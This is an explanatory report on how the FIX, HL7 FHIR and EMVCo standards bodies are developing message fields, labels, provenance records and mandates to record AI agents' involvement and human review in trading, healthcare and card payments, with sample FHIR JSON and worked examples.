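# How technical standards in trading, healthcare and payments are taking on the oversight of AI agents

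## What a message can record about an AI agent

Firms in securities trading, healthcare and card payments do much of their business through structured electronic messages, and each industry has a shared format for them. A sector protocol is such a format together with its rules of use. The main ones are FIX for securities orders, FHIR for health records and the EMV specifications for card payments. A standards body owns each protocol and decides its changes: the FIX Trading Community for FIX, HL7 International for FHIR and EMVCo for EMV.

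An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or firm, such as placing an order, writing to a patient's record or paying for goods. By the end of 2025, all three standards bodies had begun to work out how a message should show that an AI system took part, which system it was, on whose authority it acted, and who checked the result. As of December 2026, most of the work specific to agents is still in draft, and some is only a stated intention.

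### An order, a laboratory result and a card payment

Suppose a pension fund sends its broker an order to buy 10,000 shares. The fund's trading system writes the order as a FIX message, which consists of fields. Each field holds one piece of information, such as the price or the quantity, and has a fixed meaning and a number called a "tag". *The FIX Protocol*, by the FIX Trading Community, describes how fields combine into messages for events such as submitting an order or reporting a trade.

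Message fields hold little information. Cboe's *New Order Single Message Fields* lists what a new order on the company's US stock exchanges may contain. Tag 47 holds a single letter: A for a firm acting as agent for a customer, P for a firm trading on its own account, or R for a firm trading on its own account only to fill a customer's order. "Agent" here has the old legal sense of a broker working for a client. The exchange cannot tell from this field whether an order marked A came from a trader at a keyboard or from a language model.

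Before FIX, firms generally built a separate link to each trading partner. The investment bank Salomon Brothers and the fund manager Fidelity developed the format in the early 1990s for US shares, and it became a public standard in 1995, according to the FIX Trading Community, a non-profit with more than 300 member firms. Those firms own and develop the standard jointly, as the organisation explains in *What is FIX?*

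A clinic might use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) to send a patient's potassium result to a hospital. FHIR divides health data into units called resources, with one type for patients, another for care plans, and the "Observation" type for measurements such as the potassium result. FHIR is deliberately general, so HL7, which publishes it, also issues implementation guides for using it for specific purposes. HL7 approves its specifications by ballot, a formal round of voting and comment.

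A card payment in a shop works differently, because the message has to include proof of what it states. The terminal sends the card an unpredictable number, and the chip uses it to compute codes. EMVCo's *EMV® Security* (2025) explains that the terminal can check one kind of code on the spot with public-key cryptography, while the issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card) checks another remotely with a secret key. Every transaction gets a new code, so a thief who copies one gains little. The exchange also includes a check on the cardholder, typically a PIN.

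EMVCo dates from 1999 and belongs to six card networks: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. It publishes its specifications royalty-free and doesn't require anyone to use them, but each network does so under its own rules.

### Why one firm cannot add a field

A fund that wanted to mark its agent's orders could agree on a private field with its broker. The FIX Trading Community's *User Defined Fields* explains that any two firms using FIX may use tag numbers from 20000 to 39999 between themselves without registering them. But the broker may then pass the order to an exchange that was not part of the agreement and does not accept the field. In an older FIX specification for its derivatives platform, Borsa Italiana, the Italian exchange, warned that it accepted only the fields in that document and rejected unsupported ones. A broker sending an order to such an exchange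 has to remove the private field, or the exchange will reject the order.

Firms must also agree on what a field means, not just on its number. Global Trading's *FIX targets 'machine-usable' execution tags for AI agents* describes a fund manager that needed six months to map its brokers' tags into a form an AI agent could use reliably. Rebecca Healey, who co-heads the FIX working group on AI, told the magazine that the same tag can mean different things from different brokers, and that a model built on such data fails from the start. Firms therefore need a definition that everyone along the chain shares, and only the standards body can supply one. In FIX, that process runs from a working group to a public review.

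The standards body also decides how strictly each rule applies. In specifications, SHALL marks a rule as required, SHOULD as recommended and MAY as optional. A SHALL binds only firms that claim conformance, meaning that they meet the standard's requirements. They show this by passing a test or simply by declaring it. Other firms have to include a field only if a contract, a card network's rules or a law requires it. Daniel Vreeman, HL7's chief AI officer, writes in *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI* (2025) that HL7 describes how to make AI use traceable but is not a de facto regulator, and that others must decide how to use the resulting information.

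### What the recipient used to infer

When a customer puts a card in a terminal and types a PIN, the issuer treats the payment as the customer's decision. A broker that receives an order from a fund assumes a trader placed it, or at least set up the program that did. A hospital that reads a laboratory value assumes laboratory staff are responsible for it. These recipients have had little need for a message field to record that a person made the decision, because they could infer it from the circumstances.

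Agents make it harder to infer from a valid credential that a person wanted the transaction, most clearly in payments. EMVCo (2025) describes agents as new actors that can start a transaction without the consumer's direct involvement. In an interview with EMVCo, Clinton Allen, who chairs its task force on agentic payments, describes the typical case, in which a consumer tells an agent to buy something within set limits and may not be present when the payment goes through. A valid card credential still shows that someone once gave the agent the means to pay, but it is much weaker evidence that the consumer wanted this purchase.

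Trading is less clear-cut, since algorithms have placed orders there for decades. The FIX Trading Community's *Algorithmic Trading & AI* describes existing FIX fields that identify the algorithm behind a trade and its test certificate. But a conventional algorithm follows rules that its developers fixed and tested beforehand, whereas a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Hanane Dupouy-Moualil, a director of algorithmic trading at the firm BSG, told Global Trading that firms need predictable outputs where money is at risk, and that with a language model they can only narrow the range, for example by making it answer in a strict format. Knowing which agent placed an order therefore helps less in explaining why the order looks as it does than knowing which conventional algorithm placed it.

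The urgency varies by sector. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* that human traders think agents that trade on their own are still far off. The traders point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Dupouy-Moualil says staff at banks and asset managers use agents mostly to gather data and support decisions. Hospitals have moved faster with AI in general. Vreeman says some academic medical centres have more than 200 AI models, though many of these probably classify or predict and take no action.

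### Five questions for oversight

A compliance officer, a bank handling a disputed payment and a doctor deciding whether to trust a result each start from a message, and they need much the same facts about the agent behind it. Those facts answer five questions, each with its own kind of record.

| Question | Record | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Label | A short code on a piece of data saying that AI was involved, with no further detail |
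| Which system? | Provenance record | A structured account of how data came about: which system, from what inputs, when, and who reviewed it |
| On whose authority? | Agent identity | Information that lets a recipient check which agent sent a message and who answers for it |
| Within what limits? | Mandate | What a customer has authorised an agent to do, and within what limits |
| Who reviewed it? | Record of human review | The person who checked the agent's output or action |

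A provenance record can name the reviewer as well as the system, so it may include the record of human review. Establishing an agent's authority usually takes two records, because agent identity shows who is responsible for the agent, but only the mandate shows that the customer consented.

The mandate is also the hardest of these to fit into a single message, because its limits often apply over a period of time. Say a customer lets an agent spend up to €200 a month on groceries, and the agent makes five purchases of €45. The card credential is valid and the amount is under €200 each time, but the fifth purchase takes the total to €225. The issuer can catch this only if it has access to the mandate and a running total. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for Intent Services, a shared layer where the parties to a payment could register and look up what the consumer authorised,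 including cumulative budgets. EMVCo took public comments on the draft until 30 September, and no participant has to adopt Intent Services yet, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

Work on the other records is just as uneven. HL7 has drafted a label and a provenance record for health data. EMVCo says it may later develop an indicator for agentic transactions and a way to identify the agent. Visa, one of EMVCo's owners, has gone ahead with its own scheme, the *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, which lets merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved. In trading, the FIX working group on AI has proposed tags for an agent's role and intent. FIX was only starting to address the modelling and governance of agentic workflows in June 2026, according to a statement in Mondo Visione's *FIX Releases New Guidelines On Algo Testing And Certification*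 (2026).

### One label, two very different results

If an outside laboratory sends the clinic results as a PDF, an AI agent might read the document and write the values into the patient's record as FHIR Observations. HL7's sample *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results* covers this case. HL7's draft implementation guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires the clinic's system to put the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", on every resource that AI has influenced. The current text is a working build for version 1.0.0, which HL7 has not yet authorised for publication.

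The hospital now receives a potassium value of 5.9 with the label on it. The agent may have misread a normal value of 3.9 in the PDF, and nobody checked. Or the PDF may have given 5.9, which is high enough to worry a doctor, and a nurse checked the value against the PDF before saving it. The label is the same in both cases. HL7 acknowledges in the guide that the code does not show whether a clinician reviewed the output or how much of the data the AI affected.

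A provenance record could show whether a person checked an AI system's result. The fullest example in HL7's guide lists an AI system as author and a human as verifier, along with the documents and prompt given to the system. But the guide makes this record optional, and it forbids a receiving system from concluding that AI was not involved because the record is missing. A missing record also doesn't show that nobody reviewed the result, since a nurse may have checked it in a clinic that doesn't keep provenance records.

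Even a complete record may not show what the agent was allowed to do. The hospital could learn the system's name and version and the name of the nurse who reviewed the result, and still not know whether the clinic had allowed the agent to write results directly or only to propose them. The US government's guide *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* advises organisations to decide this in advance, for instance by letting an agent propose a medical order but requiring a human to sign it off.

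### Where general agent protocols fit in

Agents also have their own protocols, which are not specific to any industry. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, such as a search service or a hospital database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another, including one at a different company. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. Both protocols are now part of the same open-source body, the Agentic AI Foundation.

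This traffic already carries some of the facts needed for oversight. In the version of MCP released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request identifies the client, the software through which the agent makes the request. The sample request in the announcement contains a client name, "my-app", and a version number, "1.0". If the fund's agent uses MCP to call an order-entry tool, the tool receives the client's name with the request, then writes a FIX order and sends it to the broker. If the order has no agreed field for the name, the name stays in the tool's logs, and the broker and then the exchange receive an order that looks like any other from the fund.

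A2A can lose the information even earlier. An agent that delegates a task sees the other agent's "card", a public file with its name, abilities and address, and then the task's progress and results. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that, by design, the delegating agent does not see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. If the fund's agent hands the order to a vendor's agent, the fund may not know which model chose the price. It then could not complete a provenance record, even if the broker asked for one, unless the vendor supplied those details separately.

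The industries are looking into sending their own messages over the new protocols. FIX has put the use of its format over MCP and A2A on its agenda, Mondo Visione reported, and the US guide describes MCP as a layer on top of FHIR. This changes how a message travels but not what it contains. The FIX Trading Community designed FIX so that an order keeps the same business meaning over any transport. An order that reaches a broker over MCP might arrive with the client's name in the wrapper around it, but the broker sends the exchange a new message in a new wrapper, so the name will reach the exchange only if the order itself has a field for it.

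## How a standards body adopts a requirement

A fund, clinic or bank that wants a new field in a sector protocol has to persuade the standards body that owns the protocol. HL7 puts its specifications to a vote that anyone may join, though non-members may have to pay. EMVCo belongs to six card networks, which ask other companies for advice and comments. At the FIX Trading Community, groups of member firms do the work.

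HL7's process is the easiest to follow because HL7 publishes its working texts, change requests and voting rules. The text it put to a vote in January 2026 let developers decide whether to label data that AI had influenced, but by November its working text required the label.

### Voting at HL7

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits HL7 and enforces rules for open and fair voting. A specification begins in a work group, a committee for one subject area. The Electronic Health Records group is responsible for the AI guide. HL7's Technical Steering Committee reviews every project that leads to a ballot and every new candidate for trial use, according to a ballot notice on InfoCentral, a Canadian site for health data standards. The work group then freezes a version of its text and opens it to voting at one of four levels defined in HL7's balloting rules.

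| Ballot level | Purpose | Votes needed | What the result binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| For comment | Early feedback on a draft | No pass or fail | Nothing, and HL7 cannot publish a specification on the strength of it |
| Informative | Guidance and recommendations | 60% in favour | Nothing |
| Trial use | Text that is ready to implement but has had little real use | 60% in favour | Nothing yet; the standard is time-limited |
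| Normative | Final review of a stable text | 75% in favour, with more than half of registered voters taking part | Authoritative, with strict limits on later changes |

A trial-use standard can contain the word SHALL and still be non-binding, because a SHALL applies only to those who claim conformance. HL7 can also change a trial-use rule more freely, because its strict compatibility rules apply only once a text becomes normative.

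HL7 members have voting rights, and any interested non-member can pay to join a ballot, according to HL7's *Pay to participate in the ballot*. Everyone must sign up before voting opens. Until 2013, they could sign up until a week before it closed. HL7 moved the deadline after an ANSI audit found shortcomings in how it balanced the interests among its voters, according to Health Intersections' *Change to HL7 Ballot sign-up processes* (2013). Under the old rule, a company could have enrolled more of its own people if it saw a vote going badly.

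Voters attach comments to their votes and mark each one as affirmative or negative. A negative comment means the voter thinks HL7 should not publish until it has dealt with the problem, and one such comment makes the whole vote negative. The work group answers every comment. It can make the requested change, make a different one, refuse with reasons, or keep the idea for a later edition. A voter who accepts the answer withdraws the objection. HL7 calculates the result only after this, as the share of affirmative votes among all affirmative and negative votes.

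Some voters never withdraw their objections. In *Negative voter resistant to approved resolution*, Mark Kramer (2020) asked on HL7's chat forum what to do about a voter who rejected the work group's answer. Kramer, who later contributed to the AI guide, was working on mCODE, a guide for cancer data. It had 70 votes in favour and 13 against, and needed 50 in favour (60% of 83). Lynn Laakso replied that a trial-use guide with enough votes could go ahead with objections outstanding. HL7 explains on its blog that a normative ballot is stricter, because ANSI's rules require HL7 to show the unresolved objections to the voters again and let them change their votes.

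### How the AI label became mandatory

HL7 opened an AI Office in July 2025 under Daniel Vreeman, who already ran its standards development. The office leads HL7's AI strategy, works with regulators and runs an annual competition, which drew 73 entries from 25 countries in 2026, according to HL7 (2026). Vreeman described plans for a transparency guide in Health Data Management's *HL7 brings standardization prowess to aid wider use of trustworthy AI*. The guide's writers work almost entirely without pay.

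One of them is John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security work group. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a post on his blog, presented the label as a hint to systems that searching for a provenance record might be worthwhile. HL7 generated the ballot text on 9 December 2025, according to its *Validation Results for AITransparency* (2025). In January, developers tested their software against the draft guide at an event called a connectathon.

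In that ballot text, HL7 offered labels and provenance records as two methods and told developers to choose according to their needs. In a rewrite that spring, HL7 "strongly recommended" using both. It still did not require the label, saying that labels "may have adverse effects" in some uses. HL7 kept both statements in its summer text.

Neither version gave an example of an adverse effect. One plausible case is a doctor who distrusts a correct result because of the label, even though a nurse has checked it. HL7's broad definition of AI makes this more likely, because data of very different reliability will carry the same label. In the November text, HL7 counts as AI any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data, including software that summarises notes or interprets scans.

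The main argument for requiring labels is that they reduce searching. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 laboratory results, and AI influenced 50 of them. If all 50 have a label, the hospital's software reads a field it already has and looks for 50 provenance records. If some senders use only provenance records, the software has to search for a record for each of the 1,000 results.

Moehrke made this argument on 6 August at an online meeting, which Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) summarises. He also conceded that anyone who searches for provenance is "probably a special case anyway". That weakens the point about the burden of running 1,000 searches, since most recipients would never run them. But it gives another reason for the label, because without it those recipients would not notice that AI was involved.

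A label also helps when someone discovers a fault in an AI model or prompt. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), another post on Moehrke's blog, describes using the records to find data that may need review. The label can narrow the search, but it does not identify the model, so the hospital still needs provenance records to find the results the faulty model produced.

At the August meeting, the biggest open issue was still whether to make the label mandatory. Moehrke had come to support requiring it, and he reported that almost all the replies on Zulip, the chat forum for FHIR developers, were in favour. Those replies came from people who chose to answer, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than a vote.

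Malte Sussdorff described his own software, which runs in two German medical practices with about ten doctors. It attaches a provenance record once a doctor has approved what the AI system extracted, but it did not yet add the label. He opened a ticket during the meeting to add it, because the label lets his software show an "AI assisted" mark next to a value and fetch the details only when a doctor clicks on it. Sussdorff estimated that the original work on the guide took about an hour with an AI coding agent and a day of implementation. His product is small and recent, however, and a hospital with decades-old systems may need to do much more work.

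HL7 made the label mandatory in the autumn through tickets FHIR-54280 and FHIR-54580. It also requires receiving software to be able to recognise the label. HL7 removed the sentence about adverse effects and recorded the decision in its change list, but did not explain how it had addressed that concern.

In the same list, HL7 classes FHIR-54280 as a "compatible" change. Yet software like Sussdorff's, which attached only provenance records, complied with the balloted text and would fail the new rule. This does little practical harm as long as HL7 has not published an official edition for anyone to conform to.

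### What HL7 removed about agents

While HL7 tightened the rule on labels, it cut most of the guide's material on AI agents. The ballot text listed MCP and A2A, the general protocols that agents use to connect to tools and to each other, among the operations that developers could document. The spring rewrite was more detailed, covering human review, the other AI systems and tools involved, and guardrails, which are automated checks on an AI system's output. A developer could list a guardrail in the provenance record as an additional device.

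HL7 offered less guidance on agents that call tools or hand work to one another. It described these workflows as "complex to capture" and suggested attaching a diagram in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes. It promised an example, but the summer text still did not include one.

In the November text, HL7 lists only human review under oversight, and the requirements page no longer mentions MCP, A2A or guardrails. On a separate page about future work, HL7 says the guide does not address how to record "cascaded" AI models, where one model's output feeds the next, and says much the same about guardrails in general. That page does not mention tool calls either.

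The August meeting shows why cascades are difficult. Nikolai Ryzhikov of Health Samurai described a voice agent that fills in a questionnaire during a phone call. Gino Canessa of Microsoft pointed out that this would need three provenance records, one each for the AI that transcribes the call, the AI that extracts the answers and the AI that fills in the form. Moehrke acknowledged that the guide gave no instructions for this and agreed to add a note putting cascades out of scope for the first version.

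Developers can still record such a chain. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate resource, with a label and a provenance record, before passing the text to the next model. But there is no agreed method. Another vendor might put all the models into one provenance record, and a hospital that receives data from both would need software that can handle both arrangements.

HL7 also removed a set of experimental codes that could have added context the basic label lacks, such as a clinician's review. It replaced them with an optional way for developers to record how certain an AI system was of its inference. That information is useful to a doctor, but it comes from the system itself and cannot replace a record of human review.

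The agent material may return in other work. In November 2025, Vreeman wrote on HL7's blog that he expected the organisation to explore how specifications such as MCP and A2A fit in.

### A requirement without its own vote

The January 2026 ballot was on a text without the mandatory label. HL7's rules allow fairly large changes to trial-use standards between the vote and publication, so the work group could add the requirement while answering comments. In August, the team thought a second ballot was possible but not certain, and HL7's change list shows only the January one. If HL7 publishes without another ballot, the new SHALL will enter the standard without a formal vote.

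A normative standard would need a ballot. HL7 is preparing the sixth release of FHIR as a normative standard, and the instructions to voters in its *FHIR CI-Build* require another ballot for any change that affects implementations. They also warn that submitting a comment is not the same as voting. Opponents of the mandatory label can currently file a ticket but have no ballot in which to vote against it.

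HL7 had not published the first trial-use edition of the guide by November 2026. Its only formal release is the ballot edition, and according to its page for that edition, no official version exists. The November text is labeled "1.0.0 - STU 1", for "Standard for Trial Use", but it is still a working build. That month, its front page had only a placeholder for the plain-language summary.

According to Health Samurai, two other implementation guides are waiting to refer to this one, which puts some outside pressure on the group to finish. A guide that refers to it could go further and require a provenance record for its own purpose, which HL7's text expressly allows.

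### EMVCo's path to a draft

EMVCo took a little over nine months from an announcement to a public draft. On 20 November 2025, it announced that it was studying how to adapt three specifications to purchases by AI agents: 3-D Secure, which banks use to check a cardholder online; Payment Tokenisation, which replaces the card number with a substitute; and Secure Remote Commerce, which covers online checkout. It set up a task force on agentic payments in the first quarter of 2026.

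Outside companies take part as Associates or Subscribers, and the two groups have different access. In its newsletter for that quarter, EMVCo invited Associates to a technical meeting in Singapore in April, in person or online. All Subscribers could attend a user meeting in Utah in June. Some documents were available only to Associates, including a framework for a digital payment credential.

Associates also reviewed the agentic draft first, so they had a chance to shape it before EMVCo (2026) released it to everyone else on 1 September. Shops and consumer groups outside EMVCo then had until 30 September to comment.

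The draft, titled "Framework for Specifications", is not binding. EMVCo presents it as a basis for further discussion and possible specifications. For its contents to become binding, EMVCo would first have to turn the draft into a specification, and a card network would then have to require that specification.

Participants could discuss the comments at two meetings that EMVCo scheduled for the weeks after the deadline: a Board of Advisors meeting in Hanoi on 13–14 October and a technical meeting in Vancouver on 10–12 November. In its announcements, EMVCo invites comments from all interested parties but does not explain how its six owners vote or weigh the comments. HL7's rules, by contrast, let an objector follow a comment from submission to a decision with reasons.

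### The slower track at FIX

FIX is at an earlier stage. Members fund the FIX Trading Community and have a direct say in its standards through committees and working groups. FIX picks topics from its own regular reviews and from members' requests. Its website also has a section for public comment on standards.

In March, the FIX Trading Community's *Current Initiatives* (2026) gave the AI working group the tasks of improving the quality of the data that goes into AI tools, contributing to responses to regulators, and reviewing what agentic workflows mean for trading. None of these tasks required the group to create new fields, but it has since proposed some for an agent's role and intent.

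Another entry in the same document is much more concrete. Member firms asked for more detailed data, so the Equities Committee is working out which fields FIX needs to add for instructions to trading algorithms, the routing of their orders and updates on order status. Members have evidently not yet made an equally specific request about AI agents, perhaps because few of them let agents trade.

FIX can also be slow when the subject is well understood. In June 2026 it released recommended practices for testing algorithms, completing work that began during MiFID II, the EU trading law that took effect in 2018. If fields for AI agents took as long, firms would not have them until the mid-2030s, although a request from a regulator could speed up the work. Growing regulatory interest was one reason FIX finished the testing work.

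### Do owners write the rules to suit themselves?

Critics often suspect that the owners of industry standards write rules to suit themselves. HL7's guide is the best test of this because HL7 names the contributors and records what changed after the vote. The nine people listed include independent consultants, two employees of MITRE (a non-profit that does research for the US government), and staff of two federal agencies, NIST (which works on technical standards) and CMS (which runs Medicare). No hospital or large maker of health record software is among the listed affiliations. HL7 also credits "various LLM tools" that the contributors used.

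One contributor, Gregory Shemancik, did have something to promote. He works with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which has its own format for a model card, a structured description of an AI system. CHAI (2026) welcomed the guide as a specification that embeds this format. CHAI gained visibility from taking part, but no exclusive position, because HL7 also supports a format from the AI company Hugging Face and lets developers choose. When a commenter asked which model card HL7 preferred, HL7 answered that it was indifferent.

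The mandatory label also fits poorly with the suspicion, because it creates work for companies whose software produces AI-influenced data and mainly benefits those who receive the data. Producers did gain when guardrails and multi-agent workflows, which would have been laborious to document, were removed. But the record suggests they were removed because the problem was hard and unpaid volunteers wanted to finish a first edition. Large vendors are also absent from the list, so the companies facing the highest costs may have had little part in the drafting.

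There is less evidence about EMVCo. The November announcement was about extending EMVCo's existing specifications, while the September draft centres on a shared service for recording what a consumer has authorised. EMVCo attributes this focus to industry input but does not name the companies that asked for it. The framework covers only card payments, and EMVCo's six owners benefit if agents pay by card instead of bank transfer. This is to be expected of a card standards body and does not make the proposed rules bad. The next version will be more informative because anyone can compare it with the September draft.

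At FIX, the firms that would have to disclose their use of agents also help decide whether to create a field for disclosing it. They have an obvious reason to go slowly, and they advise regulators through the working group. But the group itself proposed the new fields, and low demand explains the slow pace about as well as reluctance does.

| Body | Owner | How it decides | Main dates | Status in December 2026 |
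|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL7 | An ANSI-accredited standards developer with members | Open ballot; 60% in favour for trial use, 75% for a normative standard | Ballot text: December 2025; vote: January 2026; label mandatory in the working text: autumn 2026 | Label requirement drafted; first trial-use edition not published as of November |
| EMVCo | Six card networks | The owners' body decides; Associates review drafts first, then the public comments | Announcement: 20 November 2025; task force: first quarter of 2026; draft: 1 September 2026 | Draft framework, binding on nobody; comments closed on 30 September |
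| FIX Trading Community | A non-profit association of member firms | Members' working groups develop proposals; the public can comment | AI working group's tasks published: March 2026; algorithm-testing guidelines: June 2026 | Fields for AI agents proposed only |

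## Labelling AI-influenced data in a health record

HL7's guide on AI transparency is still a draft, so no clinic has to follow it yet. But developers can already use the code for the label, which is in HL7's general terminology.

### The code AIAST

Every FHIR resource has a "meta" block for information about the resource itself, and this block can include a list of security labels. HL7 requires the AIAST code in that list, even if AI influenced only one element of the resource. The list is in the same place in every type of resource, so a hospital's software can check a laboratory result, a care plan and an insurance decision in the same way.

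Below is a shortened version of the potassium result that the clinic's AI agent read from a PDF. The notes after the slashes are explanations, not part of the data. A real resource would also identify the code list that contains AIAST.

```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "id": "potassium-1",
  "meta": {
    "security": [ { "code": "AIAST" } ]    // AI influenced this result
  },
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 5.9, "unit": "mmol/L" }
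}
```

HL7 uses a security label to mark the use of AI because it counts the integrity of data, meaning how complete and trustworthy the data is, as part of security. HL7 also considered a neighbouring list for general tags. According to Health Samurai, it rejected that option because AIAST was already a security label, so recipients would have had to look in two places.

The code is now the same for data that an AI wrote alone, data that an AI suggested and a person approved, and data that a person wrote with some help from an AI. In *AI use transparency in healthcare*, John Moehrke described the more ambitious goal of separating these three cases. A hospital that wants to tell them apart needs a provenance record.

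This matters most to recipients who use the label to filter data. HL7 gives the example of a company that trains an AI model on health records and wants to exclude AI-generated data, because training on it can degrade the model. A researcher who counts diabetes cases across a region can usually tolerate AI-generated data. If a clinic has 40,000 resources and 6,000 are labelled, a strict filter removes 15% of them, including results that a nurse checked against the original and reports in which an AI wrote one sentence.

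Labelling single elements can reduce the data a recipient loses by excluding AI-influenced content. Suppose a laboratory produces a blood culture report and an AI system adds the conclusion. The sender puts the code AIAST on the whole report, adds a second code, PROCESSINLINE, to show that more specific labels follow, and attaches AIAST to the conclusion. In HL7's sample, the conclusion is a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*. A recipient can drop that conclusion and keep the rest of the report.

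HL7 took this method from its existing guide on privacy labels. Labels on individual elements are optional, and some recipients' software will not read them. That software will still read the AIAST label at the top of the report and treat the whole report as AI-influenced. It may therefore discard good data, but it will not treat the AI's conclusion as a doctor's.

### Inside a provenance record

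For the potassium result, a provenance record could look like this, following the structure of HL7's samples:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [ { "reference": "Observation/potassium-1" } ],  // the result
  "recorded": "2026-11-03T09:14:00Z",        // when the clinic made this record
  "reason": [ { "coding": [ { "code": "AIAST" } ] } ],
  "agent": [
    { "type": { "coding": [ { "code": "author" } ] },
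      "who": { "reference": "Device/lab-reader-v2" } },      // the AI system
    { "type": { "coding": [ { "code": "verifier" } ] },
      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/nurse-17" } }      // the human reviewer
  ],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/lab-pdf" } },    // the input
    { "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/prompt-4" } }    // the prompt
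  ]
}
```

FHIR uses "agent" here for anyone or anything that took part, so both the nurse and the AI system in this list are agents. "Device" is also a broad term and includes software.

The ballot edition of HL7's provenance profile requires only the target, the time of recording, a reason code for AI and at least one AI device. The reviewer, the input and the prompt are optional.

A listed reviewer is stronger evidence, but the code "verifier" does not show what the person checked. A nurse who compared each value with the PDF would have the same entry as a nurse who approved 200 results with one click. Participants at an HL7 testing event in September 2025 noted that they needed to understand human review better (*Connectathon 40 Track Report*, 2025). The November text still has no code for how thorough a review was.

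A record can also be correctly formatted but inaccurate. In HL7's sample for a blood culture, the AI's work begins in June 2017, but the recording date is June 2016. The dates are evidently placeholders, but none of the constraints HL7 lists for the ballot edition compares them, so software that checks only the format would accept the same mistake in a real record.

The Device entry describes the AI system. HL7 requires the entry's type to be "Artificial-Intelligence" and provides fields for the manufacturer, model number, version and responsible organisation. Software must support these fields, but a clinic may leave them empty. A record can therefore comply with the profile while showing only that some AI system wrote the result.

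The model card can add details such as who built the model and what data it learned from. HL7 puts the card in a DocumentReference, FHIR's resource for attaching files. If an AI system always uses the same card, the Device entry can link to it. Otherwise, the provenance record can link to it directly. The two supported formats are Hugging Face's, which is text with a structured header, and the Coalition for Health AI's, which is XML, often with a PDF for people to read.

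HL7 sets no minimum content for either, though participants in the 2025 event had asked what the minimum should be. One of HL7's examples shows how little the format guarantees. Its "model card" is a Hugging Face test file that describes a small image dataset, and an older HL7 sample attaches the same file to a large language model.

Prompts raise a privacy problem because they often combine fixed instructions with a patient's notes, test results and personal details. Anyone allowed to read the provenance record may then see clinical data they could not otherwise open. HL7 recommends, but does not require, that clinics protect such prompts. The older sample contains its prompt twice, once as plain text and once in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

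A clinic can avoid much of this by storing the instructions once, without patient data, and linking to the patient's records separately. HL7's format supports both steps. The links still show which records the AI used, but a reader needs permission to open those records.

### Why an empty search proves little

A provenance record points to the result it describes, but the result does not point back. To find the record, the hospital has to search for it:

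```
GET [base]/Provenance?target=Observation/potassium-1&reason=AIAST
```

"[base]" stands for the address of the server. The search returns every AI-related provenance record for that potassium result.

Developers at the 2025 event complained that this made provenance hard to work with. In *AI use transparency in healthcare*, Moehrke called the difficulty an educational issue. He suggested that the recipient could use the label as a cue to search for the provenance record, or use a FHIR option, "_revinclude", that fetches results together with the records that point to them. The sender could also put the provenance record inside the result. These remedies work only if someone has made the record.

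A search that finds nothing may mean that no AI took part. It may also mean that the clinic does not keep provenance records, or that it keeps them on its own server and sent the hospital only the result. HL7 therefore tells recipients to rely on the label instead.

A missing label is much better evidence that AI was not involved, but only if the sender follows the guide. HL7 describes the label as a declaration by the system that produces the data, and that system determines whether AI was involved. The guide does not cover detecting undeclared AI. If a doctor pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a note, the record system may be unable to detect it, and the note will then go out without a label.

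Another gap is that HL7's guide covers only FHIR, while many health systems still exchange data in older formats such as HL7 version 2 and CDA (used for clinical documents). HL7 may extend the guide to both later. Until then, a hospital that receives a version 2 message without an AI label cannot tell from the missing label whether AI influenced the data.

### Recalling a faulty model

Provenance records are most useful when someone discovers that an AI system has been making mistakes. Suppose the clinic with 40,000 resources and 6,000 labels learns that version 2 of its laboratory reader misplaces decimal points. That version produced 1,500 of the labelled resources. The clinic has provenance records for 60% of its labelled resources, spread evenly across its AI systems.

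HL7 describes the search for this case:

```
GET [base]/Provenance?agent=Device/lab-reader-v2
```

It returns the records that name the faulty version, and each record leads to the data that the version wrote.

| Group | Resources | Produced by the faulty version | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, with a provenance record | 3,600 | 900 | Finds the 900 with the search |
| Labelled, without a provenance record | 2,400 | 600 | Checks all 2,400 |
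| Not labelled | 34,000 | None, if the labelling is complete | Leaves them aside |

The search finds 900 of the 1,500 affected resources. The other 600 are among the 2,400 labelled resources that have no provenance record, and the label doesn't show which AI system wrote them. At five minutes each, checking those 2,400 would take 200 hours. If every labelled resource had a provenance record, the search would find all 1,500.

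The label still saves a lot of work. Without it, the 600 could be any of the 36,400 resources that lack a provenance record, and checking them all would take more than 3,000 hours.

The even spread is a generous assumption, because clinics are more likely to start keeping provenance on a particular date, perhaps with a software update. If version 2 ran before that date, the search would find nothing, and all 1,500 affected resources would be among the 2,400. A hurried manager could easily conclude from the empty result that no resources were affected.

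The clinic also has to give each version its own Device entry. If versions 1 and 2 shared one entry and produced the same number of resources, half the search results would come from the sound version, and the clinic would have to separate the two versions' resources by date. HL7 suggests a new Device entry whenever a clinic changes the software, the model or the prompt.

Some resource types, including Observation, can name a device directly. If the clinic's software filled in that field, a second search could find some of the missing 600 resources that have no provenance record. The clinic's search covers only its own server, so a hospital that has already received resources from the clinic has to run its own search. It can do that only if it also received the provenance records or the device's name.

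The clinic can trace a bad input the same way. If the laboratory withdraws a PDF, the clinic can search for every provenance record that lists that PDF as an entity. It can also trace a flawed prompt if it stored the prompt as a separate document, which is another reason to store shared instructions separately. The search won't find a prompt stored inside a provenance record, so staff would have to open the records to look for it.

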